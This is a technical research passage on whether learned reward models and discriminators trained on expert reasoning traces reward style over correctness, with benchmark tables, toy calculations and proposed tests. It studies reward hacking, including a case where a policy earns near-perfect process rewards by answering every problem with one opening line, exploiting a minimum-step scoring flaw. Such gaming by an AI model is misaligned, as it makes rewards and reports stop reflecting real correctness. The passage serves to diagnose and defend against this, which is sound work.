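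| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong response was more elaborate. In mathematics, its accuracy was 28.4% on these Hard comparisons and averaged 76.7% across the Easy and Normal ones. It evidently had some ability to recognise correct solutions, but a more elaborate style in the wrong response usually outweighed it.

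If we assume that the differences in score follow bell curves of equal width, the Skywork model's three accuracies correspond to average differences of 1.23, 0.67 and −0.09 standard deviations in favour of the right response. Half the distance between the Easy and Hard values is 0.66, so elaborate style raised the score about as much as correctness did. This comparison is rough because the accuracies combine four subjects and style changes of different sizes.

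The SOLAR model has the highest Hard accuracy among the top 20 models, but its Easy accuracy is even lower than its Hard accuracy, which suggests that it favours plainer responses. High Hard accuracy therefore does not show that a model ignores style, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is more informative. For a reward learned from expert traces, which comparison is difficult depends on the expert's style. If the expert writes tersely, the difficult comparison is between a terse wrong trace and an elaborate correct one, which *RM-Bench* counts as Easy.

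The benchmark does not fully separate style from content. Concise mathematical solutions average about 320 tokens and detailed plain ones about 500, so the concise ones may omit steps that a reader needs. Some of the preference for detailed solutions could therefore be a reasonable preference for complete ones. The "right" solutions also have correct answers, but their reasoning may not be correct.

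More importantly for the style-swap test, one model wrote almost all of *RM-Bench*, so the benchmark varies length and formatting but not the other habits a classifier uses to tell models apart. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses it to test for stylistic bias, but the scores in the table date from 2024 and are weak evidence about the newest reward models.

### How the score is computed

The way a reward model computes its score can also make it depend on particular words. An *explicit* reward model adds a layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of a response into a number. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x is

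β log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ),

where π is the language model after training, πref is usually the same model before training, and β is a constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from the same language models.

In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. A model that merely failed to generalise would be right about 50% of the time, so the implicit models reliably preferred the wrong response.

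Razin and colleagues explain this by analysing how one training step changes the reward of other responses. Probabilities have to sum to one, so making the words of a preferred response more likely can make other suitable words less likely, including those of its paraphrase. Lowering the probability of a rejected response can likewise make its paraphrases more likely. For an explicit model, the effect on another response depends on how similar the two responses' internal representations are, and paraphrases usually have similar ones. The analysis assumes that these representations stay fixed during training, but in the experiments they could change.

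The difference was also large in mathematics. After training on the RewardMATH collection, the explicit and implicit models were both about 97% accurate on new examples from it. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which express similar content differently, the explicit models were 98.8% accurate and the implicit ones 51.5%. The explicit models' score may overstate how well they judge mathematics, because *reWordBench* showed that the answer format alone is enough to identify the better response in those pairs.

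Liu and colleagues found the reverse ranking on *RM-Bench*, where implicit reward models were 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate than explicit ones with each of four training sets. The studies need not conflict, because a change of subject may affect the ranking differently from a change of wording. Implicit models also did better when Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, with 72.0% accuracy against 62.1%. Liu and colleagues' comparison involved a similar change of subject, since its reward models learned mainly from general preference data and much of *RM-Bench* is mathematics and code.

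Fanconi and colleagues' discriminators have the explicit form. This may help them recognise a reworded trace, but they can still favour the expert's style, because internal representations encode style as well as meaning.

### Judges that favour their own family

Discriminators start from pretrained language models, which may already have preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families favour responses from their own family when judging. For each of 194 chat prompts, a judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own responses.

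How much more support a judge gives its own family than other families depends on the quality of the responses as well as on favouritism. Qwen gave its own family 16.0 percentage points more support and Yi gave its own no extra support, but Qwen's responses were generally the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Awuni and colleagues instead held the responses fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The difference was 7.6 points in both cases, and it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

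A style-swap test with natural traces can mislead in the same way. If the expert's traces score higher than the third model's, the expert may just write better solutions. Scoring the same traces with discriminators built on different language models holds quality fixed and can reveal whether a discriminator favours traces from its own model family. The tester has to standardise the scores before comparing them, because each discriminator has its own scale.

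Part of the family preference may come from familiarity. The judges gave tokens in responses from their own family a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat the reduction as descriptive, not as proof that familiarity causes the preference. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict support, but it would miss details such as the use of lists.

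The reward may give a bonus to traces from a third model in the discriminator's own family, which would hide part of the penalty for not writing like the expert. Choosing a third model from another family avoids this bonus. If the expert belongs to the discriminator's family, its traces may receive the bonus instead, so the tester should compare discriminators from several families.

Chat responses often have no single right answer, so the size of the effect in reasoning traces is uncertain. Giving the judge the correct answer may reduce favouritism. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B had only a small preference for its own answers when it was given the reference answer. A discriminator usually has no such reference when it scores a trace.

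The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses. A critic that compares traces in pairs may have the same problem, so a tester should show it each pair in both orders. Averaging the results cancels a fixed preference for one position, but a pair whose winner changes with the order then counts as a tie, which can make a real preference for a style look weaker than it is.

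### Applying the test to a reward learned from expert traces

None of the crossed results above comes from a reward learned from expert traces. *RM-Bench* tested preference reward models, and Awuni and colleagues tested language models instructed to act as judges.

Fanconi and colleagues already have most of the materials for such a test. Their revised method trains on correct and incorrect traces in both the expert's and the policy's style. Scoring new traces of all four kinds would give a crossed test, but their main experiments do not report the average reward for each kind. They also used rewards to choose among another model's traces, but all the candidates for a problem came from that model, so a correct trace in its style never competed with an incorrect one in the expert's style.

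A direct test could start with 200 arithmetic problems, each with an expert solution and a corrupted version of it. Two models from outside the discriminator's family would rewrite both versions, and people would check that the rewrites kept the original steps and errors. The tester would then count, separately for each rewriting model, how often the correct trace in that model's style scored higher than the corrupted trace in the expert's style.

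The baseline is the same reward's accuracy on pairs written in matching styles. If the reward preferred the correct trace in 85% of those pairs but only 60% of the crossed ones, accuracy would have dropped 25 points because style competed with correctness. With 200 independent problems, the 60% figure would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop, but detecting a drop of only a few points would require more problems.

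## Can the training data be arranged so that the reward stops following style?

A discriminator learns the log ratio between the traces it receives as positives and those it receives as negatives. If every positive comes from the expert and every negative from the policy, the label can be predicted from the source alone, and any habit that identifies the source will affect the reward. Anyone whose reward fails the paraphrase or style-swap test can therefore start by changing which traces are used as positives and negatives.

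### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, encountered this problem when they learned rewards for chat models from demonstrations. To address it, they fine-tuned a language model on the demonstrations, then used its replies from after fine-tuning as positives and its replies from before fine-tuning as negatives. Because the demonstrations are not part of the comparison, the reward cannot learn habits of the demonstrator that the model did not pick up.

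The reward can still learn the habits that the model did pick up, and fine-tuning transfers phrasing easily. In the two-feature example, suppose fine-tuning raises the policy's accuracy from 60% to 70% and its use of the phrase from 5% to 85%. The log ratio between the two versions then gives 0.44 points for a right answer and 4.68 for the phrase. Style counted about twice as much as correctness in the original reward, and now it counts more than ten times as much. That may be acceptable in a chat model, where people often want the demonstrator's manner too, but it is a poor result for a reasoning reward.

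Using the fine-tuned model for the negatives and the expert for the positives works better in this example. The expert is right 95% of the time and uses the phrase in 90% of traces, so a right answer is worth 2.10 points and the phrase 0.46. But fine-tuning never copies all of the expert's habits. A discriminator will find the ones it missed, and they identify the expert just as reliably as the phrase did.

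### Labelling traces by their answers

Fanconi and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained with labels based on source can separate the expert's outputs from the policy's by "source/style artifacts rather than reasoning quality". Their method, reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL), keeps both sources but changes the labels.

For the first 250 steps, only the discriminator trains, using traces from the untrained policy. In each of the next 400 steps, the policy writes eight traces per problem, and a program compares each final answer with the expert's. Traces whose answers match join the expert traces as positives, and the rest become negatives, along with corrupted copies of the expert traces. The discriminator then makes three updates for each policy update. It trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives from the 50 most recent batches, which include text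 from slightly earlier versions of the policy.

Each set now contains text from both sources, so the source is much less informative. Suppose that the discriminator cannot judge correctness and only detects whether a trace contains the phrase. Each problem has one expert trace, one corrupted copy of it and eight policy traces, and 60% of the policy traces agree with the expert. The table shows how much the phrase adds to the score under different arrangements.

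| Positives | Negatives | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Policy | +5.14 |
| Expert | Policy and corrupted expert | +3.98 |
| Expert and agreeing policy | Disagreeing policy | +1.54 |
| Expert and agreeing policy | Disagreeing policy and corrupted expert | −0.32 |

In the third arrangement, for example, each problem supplies 5.8 positives on average, of which 0.90 + 0.24 = 1.14, or 19.7%, contain the phrase, compared with 5% of the negatives. Adding the corrupted expert traces puts the phrase into more of the negatives, and the phrase's effect almost disappears.

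The balance shifts as the policy improves. When 90% of its traces agree with the expert, few policy traces are left among the negatives, and more than half of the negatives are corrupted expert traces. The phrase then lowers the score by 1.80, so the discriminator penalises the expert's style. Weighting the traces so that expert text makes up the same share of the positives and the negatives would prevent this.

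A corrupted trace removes style as a clue because it matches the original word for word up to the error. The same opening sentences appear once with a positive label and once with a negative one, so scoring them high or low doesn't help the discriminator. This works for GSM8K, where a program edits the expert's text. For MMLU-Pro and MedReason, Fanconi and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.2 to write a plausible argument for each wrong option. They told it to match the formatting of the correct reasoning, but a model's choice of words usually identifies it even without formatting. If ChatGPT-5.2's habits appear only among the negatives, the discriminator can again infer the label from style. To avoid this, one could have the same model rewrite the correct traces and add the rewrites to the positives.

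### What each ingredient contributed

Fanconi and colleagues tested the types of corruption on GSM8K with a Qwen2.5-3B policy and an interval reward. Each row of the table appears to add one type to those in the rows above it.

| Training data | Policy accuracy | Best-of-N gain | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by source | 31% | 4 points | 0.62 | 8 points |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 8 points | 0.77 | 22 points |
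| + changed numbers | 58% | 10 points | 0.78 | 34 points |
| + final answer swapped with an earlier number | 56% | 15 points | 0.84 | 27 points |
| + flipped operators | 56% | 18 points | 0.85 | 31 points |

The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 with labels by source to 0.47 with answer agreement and 0.54 with all the corruptions. Its correlation with format fell from 0.28 at an earlier stage to 0.11 with all the corruptions, but it is unclear from the caption which earlier stage that was. If it was the stage with labels by source, answer agreement and the corruptions may both have contributed to the fall, but if it was the stage with answer agreement alone, the corruptions caused it.

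Answer agreement accounts for 15 points of the 23-point gain in AUROC, four-fifths of the rise in correlation with correctness, and all of the lasting gain in policy accuracy. The corruptions helped mainly with reranking, raising the accuracy of the selected traces from 64% to 74% while leaving the policy's accuracy at 56%.

The best-of-N gain rose from 8 to 18 points, and half of that rise came from swapping the final answers. This corruption leaves every step valid and changes only the last number, so the discriminator can detect it by checking whether the answer matches the last calculation. That check is useful, but it does little to test whether the steps are valid.

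GRPO does not need calibrated outputs, and good calibration is not evidence of good ranking, so the rise in calibration error is less worrying than it looks. It still matters to anyone who wants to read the outputs as probabilities or reject steps below a fixed score. They would need new problems with known answers to recalibrate the outputs.

These results come from one small model on one dataset, and other details of training evidently matter. Elsewhere, Fanconi and colleagues report 68.9% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.77 and a calibration error of 6 points for the same model with the same type of reward on GSM8K. The difference in accuracy is larger than any the corruptions produced. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert traces brought this model to 63.8% accuracy, higher than any policy in the ablation.

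### How answer agreement resembles an answer check

Fanconi and colleagues point out that answer agreement needs no external verifier, since the expert's trace supplies the answer. But GSM8K's expert solutions end in the known answers, so comparing a trace's answer with the expert's is the same as checking it against the known answer.

They also trained policies directly on an answer check and treated the results as an upper bound. On GSM8K, these policies reached 89.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, 83.3% with Llama3.1-8B and 91.6% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 85.8%, 80.6% and 90.4% for policies trained on the best learned rewards. Someone with only the demonstrations could have built the answer check without a discriminator and trained a slightly more accurate policy. Unlike the answer check, the learned reward can also score traces for new problems that have no expert answer.

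Agreement with the expert is a noisier label when there are few possible answers. A policy that guesses on a ten-option question matches the expert's answer one time in ten, and its reasoning then counts as a positive example. Labels can also be wrong when the expert is wrong, because a policy trace with the right answer then counts as a negative example.

An essay or a financial analysis usually has no short answer to compare. A language model could judge whether two conclusions agree, but its judgment might also depend on style, and then the labels would too. Without answer agreement, the options are to label traces by source, to add corruptions, or both. In the ablation, labeling by source gives poor results. The ablation doesn't test corruptions without answer agreement, which is the result someone working on essays would most need.

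The phrase calculation suggests that corruptions alone would help only a little. They lower the phrase's effect from 5.14 to 3.98 points when the negatives contain eight policy traces for each corrupted one, and to 2.30 when they contain equal numbers of each. Using only corrupted expert traces as negatives would lower the effect to zero. But the discriminator's training data would then include none of the policy's text, so its scores for that text would depend entirely on how well it generalised from artificial errors.

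### Corruptions as training data and as tests

Fanconi and colleagues' discriminators located errors of the kinds they had trained on, which is only weak evidence that they can locate unfamiliar ones. A discriminator might recognise a flipped operator through a side effect of the edit, such as a clash with the next line. Using new problems does not fix this, because the edit has the same side effect on every problem.

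With three types of error, a tester can train three discriminators, each on two of the types, and test each one on expert traces with the third type inserted. If a flipped operator lowers the score by 2.0 points after training on flipped operators but by only 0.3 without it, most of the drop depends on having seen that type of edit. A tester could run part of this test with the existing discriminators from the ablation, using the one trained on changed numbers but not on flipped operators to score traces with flipped operators.

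Withholding an error type from training tests the training recipe rather than the finished reward. If the final discriminator trains on all three types, results from runs that withheld one type estimate how it would treat a fourth. Testing the final reward itself requires errors from another source, preferably natural ones that a person has marked. The tester should choose these errors before looking at any scores, because a team that keeps adding corruptions to the training data until the reward passes has in effect trained on the test.

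The same reasoning applies to paraphrases. A reward trained to give equal scores to one model's paraphrases of the same text should be tested on paraphrases by a different model that change different features.

### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues used *reWordBench*, their collection of altered response pairs, to test a remedy for the accuracy drops they had measured. They trained a preference reward model with a penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. They compared it with a standard model and with one that received the paraphrases only as extra training data. The table shows the standard model and the one with the penalty.

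| Type of prompt | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, penalty | Altered pairs, standard | Altered pairs, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs for three of the four types of prompt. Wu and colleagues emphasise that on difficult chat prompts it roughly halved the fall in accuracy between the original and altered pairs, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety prompts the fall also shrank, from 9.2 to 5.8 points, even though the model with the penalty did worse on both the original and the altered pairs. A smaller fall therefore doesn't by itself show that the model improved.

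The benefit extended to changes that were not in the training data. For reasoning prompts, the average fall under changes other than paraphrase shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the fall under paraphrase itself grew from 4.9 to 5.5. Paraphrase training therefore seems to have made the model steadier on reasoning in general, but not under paraphrase. The penalty model was also more useful for alignment. A language model aligned with it won up to 59% of comparisons against one aligned with the standard reward model.

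A simplified calculation shows what such a penalty can do for a reward learned from expert traces. Suppose training chooses the value w of the phrase to minimise

(w − 5.14)² + λw²,

where the first term is the cost of departing from the log ratio and the second is the penalty for changing the score when a paraphraser removes the phrase. The best value is w = 5.14 / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the phrase is worth 2.57 points, still slightly more than a right answer, and with λ = 4 it is worth 1.03. The value of a right answer stays at 2.54 only if the paraphraser never changes the reasoning. If it sometimes repairs an error, the penalty also teaches the reward that errors do not matter. The penalty also leaves alone any habit that survives paraphrasing, such as the expert's preferred method.

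### Changing quality on purpose

A penalty on paraphrases teaches a reward model what to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that also uses examples to teach the model what to notice. Crome starts from ordinary preference data, i.e. pairs of answers in which one is preferred. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version in each of these *causal augmentations*.

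The worse versions resemble corrupted expert traces, but the improved versions also put the rewriting model's text among the preferred answers, which R-AIRL does not do. The rewriting model's habits then do not predict the label, though only when its text is about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Srivastava and colleagues also keep only the pairs that an earlier reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence, which could upset this balance.

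One way to teach the reward model to ignore style is to pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so any difference in score must come from something else, perhaps length or formatting. Training pushes the predicted preference towards 50%, which means equal scores. The method is attractive because nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

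For reasoning traces, one could show the discriminator a policy trace and an expert trace of the baker's problem, both placed under a question about train times, and label them a tie. A reward that always gave 5.14 points for the phrase would violate the tie. The discriminator would also have to read the question, which the reward models in earlier tests often hardly used. However, a flexible network could satisfy the training objective by giving all mismatched traces the same score and still rewarding the phrase when the question matches. The ties therefore discourage a preference for style without ruling it out. In some tied pairs, only one trace has a false calculation, so the discriminator also has to learn that "4 × 12 = 46" matters only when the trace matches the question.

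Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, though their introduction also gives the figure as 4.5%. The largest gains were 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome was also more robust than the baselines on *reWordBench*, and it chose better samples on GSM8K and two other benchmarks at every group size they tried. The gains with large groups are relevant because rare traces with a misleading style tend to be chosen there. All these results concern rewards learned from preferences. Someone applying Crome to expert traces would have to rely on a language model to make a step worse or better, and language models often miss gaps in reasoning.

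### Rewards that a person can read

Every method so far leaves the reward inside a neural network, where a tester can only infer what it responds to. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead learns rewards from expert demonstrations as Python programs. A language model is shown examples of expert behaviour and writes a first set of programs that should score the expert's states high and those of a random policy low. An evolutionary search then selects programs that separate the two groups well, prompts the language model to correct them using the states they score wrongly, and keeps the best. The search can repeat after a policy has trained on the best program, with the policy's attempts added to the examples that should score low.

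Sapora and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, mazes and Android phone tasks. The table gives average returns for four simulated robots, where higher is better. GAIL, the imitation method from the robotics precedent, used 200 demonstrations in this comparison. The last column gives the returns from training on the true reward.

| Robot | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
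| Hopper | 2143 | 2056 | 2212 |
| Walker | 2072 | 1982 | 2675 |
| Ant | 5707 | 5521 | 6239 |
| Humanoid | 5809 | 6521 | 6455 |

The programs were about as good as GAIL's neural discriminator on three robots and worse on the humanoid. Using code for the reward therefore sacrifices little performance on these tasks, where a program can read positions and speeds directly. Finding a reward took about 2,000 language model calls per task.

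The search still selects programs for telling the expert from others, so using style can help a program get selected, as with any discriminator. On the baker's problem, the search might well produce a program that adds five points for "Let us take this step by step", but a person can find that line and delete it. In an optional step, the language model picks out the expert states that solve the task and moves the expert's other states to the negatives. This makes style less useful because it puts expert material on both sides, as R-AIRL's corruptions do.

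This approach is much harder to apply to written reasoning, which Sapora and colleagues did not test. A short program can recompute 4 × 12, but it cannot easily determine that a sale should reduce the number of rolls. A program that called a language model to decide this would again hide the judgment inside a neural network. For traces, readable code may be more useful as a diagnostic. If the search finds a program that separates expert from policy traces using only word counts and layout, its source code shows features that the neural reward could be using, and each can be checked with a paraphrase test.

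## Do tests on a fixed reward predict what happens when a policy is trained against it?

The tests so far score a fixed set of traces with a fixed reward. During training, the policy starts to write traces that the tests did not include, and in most methods that learn from expert traces, the reward changes too. A reward can therefore pass every test and still train a policy to get high scores without answering well.

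### How the policy leaves the tested traces

In the two-feature example, the policy is right 60% of the time and uses the phrase in 5% of its traces, so its average reward is −2.55. Getting every answer right would raise the average by 1.02 points (0.4 × 2.54), while opening every trace with the phrase would raise it by 4.88 points (0.95 × 5.14) without changing accuracy.

Traces from the untrained policy give little hint of this because the phrase is so rare in them. How hard training pushes on a feature depends on the feature's effect on the score and on p, the share of traces that have it. For a small increase in the log odds of the feature, the average reward rises in proportion to

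pull = effect on the score × p(1 − p).

At the start, the pull is 2.54 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.61 for correctness and 5.14 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.24 for the phrase. Early training therefore favours right answers, and the reward looks sound. But as the phrase spreads, its pull grows. It exceeds that of correctness once about 14% of traces contain the phrase, and reaches 1.29 when half of them do.

This calculation assumes the policy can change both features equally easily. In practice, phrasing is easier to change, so style will probably dominate sooner than calculated.

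### Best-of-N over a range of N

Best-of-N selection reproduces some of the optimization pressure on a reward without training a policy. With the example reward, accuracy rose at small N but had fallen again by N = 16, so the tester should try several values of N.

The highest-scoring trace is right in two cases. Either at least one right trace contains the phrase, or no trace contains the phrase and at least one is right. Right traces with the phrase make up 3% of the policy's output, traces without the phrase 95%, and wrong traces without the phrase 38%. The accuracy of the selected trace is therefore

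(1 − 0.97^N) + (0.95^N − 0.38^N).

| N | A right trace has the phrase | No phrase, but a right trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 79.4% | 90.8% |
| 16 | 38.6% | 44.0% | 82.6% |
| 32 | 62.3% | 19.4% | 81.6% |
| 64 | 85.8% | 3.8% | 89.5% |
| 128 | 98.0% | 0.1% | 98.1% |

In small groups, the phrase rarely appears and the reward ranks traces by correctness. In groups of 16 or 32, the phrase often appears in a wrong trace and in no right one, so the wrong trace scores highest. In very large groups, some right trace usually has the phrase too, and accuracy recovers. A tester who tried only N = 4 or only N = 64 would see accuracy rise from 60% to about 90%, miss the dip in between that reveals the fault, and probably approve the reward. If the reward ignored correctness whenever the phrase was present, accuracy would fall back towards 60% and stay there.

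One batch of samples is enough for the whole curve. The tester samples M traces per problem and ranks them by score. The trace in position i is the best of a random group of N with probability

C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the correct traces gives the expected accuracy at N. The estimate becomes noisy as N approaches M, so for a curve up to N = 64 it is better to sample at least 128 traces.

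Two studies have published curves of this kind for rewards learned from expert demonstrations. In the revised study by Fanconi and colleagues, the gain was larger with 16 samples than with two in 17 of 18 settings. The exception was the sparse reward for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, which no longer gave any gain at 16 samples. Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament in which their critic compared pairs of answers and decided each match by a majority of four votes. On DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 57.8% with one answer to 63.4% with four and 68.4% with 16. Neither study went beyond 16 samples, and at 16 the example reward is still near the bottom of its dip.

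Even a long curve covers only text that the policy already writes occasionally. A kind of trace that appears once in a million samples will almost never appear in a group of 64, but training can make it common.

### What benchmark scores predict

Researchers have compared test scores with training results mainly for reward models trained on human preferences. The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The researchers then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the benchmark score predicted the results much less well.

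The policy was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family. It began with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and training it directly on preference data raised that to 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to roughly the same level as the version trained directly on preference data, so a higher benchmark score made no visible difference within that range.

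Some of the top-scoring reward models did worse, often failing to improve the policy at all. They had started from a different model than the policy had, or had been trained on different prompts. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained a Tulu policy poorly, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same Llama base model. *RewardBench 2* recommends repeating a good reward model's training recipe on one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The tests here should therefore use traces from the policy that will be trained, since good scores on another model's traces may not carry over.

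The comparison probably understates how much can go wrong. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best intermediate version of the policy across several training settings. If a policy improved and then declined as it learned to exploit the reward, reporting only its best version would hide the decline.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit the preferences of individual users, reports weaker correlations. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-N performance and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, where 1 means identical order. Two older benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or below. However, all the published values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures cannot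 show whether the benchmark predicts training results.

Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. *RewardBench 2* cites Razin and colleagues' finding, from a separate study to their work on implicit rewards, that training also depends on how much scores vary among the policy's responses to the same prompt. If correct traces always score slightly higher than incorrect ones, the AUROC is perfect, but a small amount of noise or style can outweigh the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help because it enlarges the noise as much as the signal.

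### High process rewards and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against process reward models of the kind they had tested with reworded and corrupted solutions. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the problems came from the 2024 AIME, and the reward model's score was the only reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. Their detailed results differ between the two reward models:

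| Reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | To 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The Skywork model's score is supposed to estimate the probability that a solution will succeed. At the start of training, its estimate of 0.1 was fairly close to the actual success rate. By the end, its estimate had risen to 0.8, but almost none of the solutions were correct.

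The earlier result on rewording a trained policy's solutions comes from the Skywork run. Training raised the average score on the 2025 AIME, which the policy had not trained on, by 0.395 points. Rewording the solutions removed 0.169 points, or 43%, of that gain.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% of the gain to style and the other 57% to content. But content that survives rewording can still be wrong, and they describe the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so most of the 57% probably didn't come from correct answers either. The 43% is therefore better read as the share of the gain that depended on wording, and the share unrelated to correctness is probably larger.

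The experiment also made it hard for any reward to raise accuracy, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solves almost no AIME problems. If 3% of its traces are right, a group of eight contains a right one only 22% of the time. In the other groups, even a perfect answer check would give every trace the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A flawed reward still gives those traces different scores, for reasons unrelated to whether their answers are right. Training the same policy on an answer check would have shown how much accuracy there was to gain, but Tiwari and colleagues report no such run. The result shows that the reward can rise without accuracy rising, but not how much accuracy a policy that can solve a good share of its problems would lose when trained on the same reward.

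The Qwen model is the better test of whether static results predict training, because Tiwari and colleagues used the same version for both. For Skywork, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model but trained against a smaller one. Rewording changed the Qwen model's scores by only 0.01 on average, while a false assumption lowered them by 0.78. The model also resisted a direct search for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions, although the search succeeded against the smaller Skywork model. Yet in training the Qwen model failed faster and more completely than Skywork. The policy ended up answering every problem with the single line "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

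This failure follows from how the score is computed. The model scores each step using only the question and the text up to that step, and the whole trace gets its lowest step score. Cutting off the end of a trace doesn't change the earlier step scores, so it can never lower the minimum and will often raise it, and a trace that stops before its first mathematical claim contains no wrong steps.

None of the static tests included unfinished traces, so none could find this fault. A tester could have found it in minutes by cutting correct solutions off after one step and comparing the scores. That is a reason to add empty and unfinished traces to the tests, but another reward will have a different fault that nobody thought to test for.

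### Training curves for rewards learned from expert traces

For each training run, Fanconi and colleagues plot the average learned reward, the discriminator's accuracy and the policy's accuracy on held-out problems. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, they found that the reward can rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, and that this happened more often when the reward scored more of the tokens. They suggest that a dense reward passes on each of the discriminator's token-level mistakes, which makes the signal noisier. The policy's final accuracy on this dataset was 48.5% with the sparse reward, 50.6% with the interval reward and 43.8% with the dense reward. These figures come from the version of each policy with the best validation accuracy, so they don't reflect any later decline.

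Their results also allow a rough check of whether reranking predicts training. Each cell of the next table gives the gain from using a reward to choose the best of 16 samples, followed by the accuracy of the policy trained against that reward. The samples came from models fine-tuned on the expert traces, so the three rewards in each row ranked the same kind of text.

| Policy and dataset | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
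|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +11.3, 85.8% | +8.3, 78.8% | +11.1, 38.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | +3.7, 80.6% | +5.9, 67.6% | +6.5, 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | +10.3, 90.4% | +8.1, 87.8% | +9.2, 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | +7.0, 48.5% | +4.1, 50.6% | +0.5, 43.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | −0.2, 43.3% | +4.4, 36.6% | +3.2, 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | +8.7, 55.6% | +2.2, 53.5% | +4.7, 55.1% |

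Each row contains three pairs of rewards. In 10 of the 18 pairs, the reward with the larger reranking gain also produced the more accurate policy, barely more than the nine expected by chance. This happened in 10 of 12 pairs for the two Qwen policies and in none of the six for Llama. The largest mismatch was for the dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. It was almost as good at reranking as the sparse reward, and its gain rose steadily with N, but the policy trained with it was 47 points less accurate. On MMLU-Pro, the best of the three Llama policies was trained with the reward whose gain vanished at N = 16.

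Some of the differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, and six rows are not much evidence. The rewards are also the versions that Fanconi and colleagues saved from joint training, whereas each policy had learned from all the earlier versions. A reward may have been poor when the policy needed it and improved later. The *rePIRL* experiment that froze a learned reward and trained a new policy on it comes closest to testing a fixed reward. That reward worked well for both reranking and training, but it is a single case.

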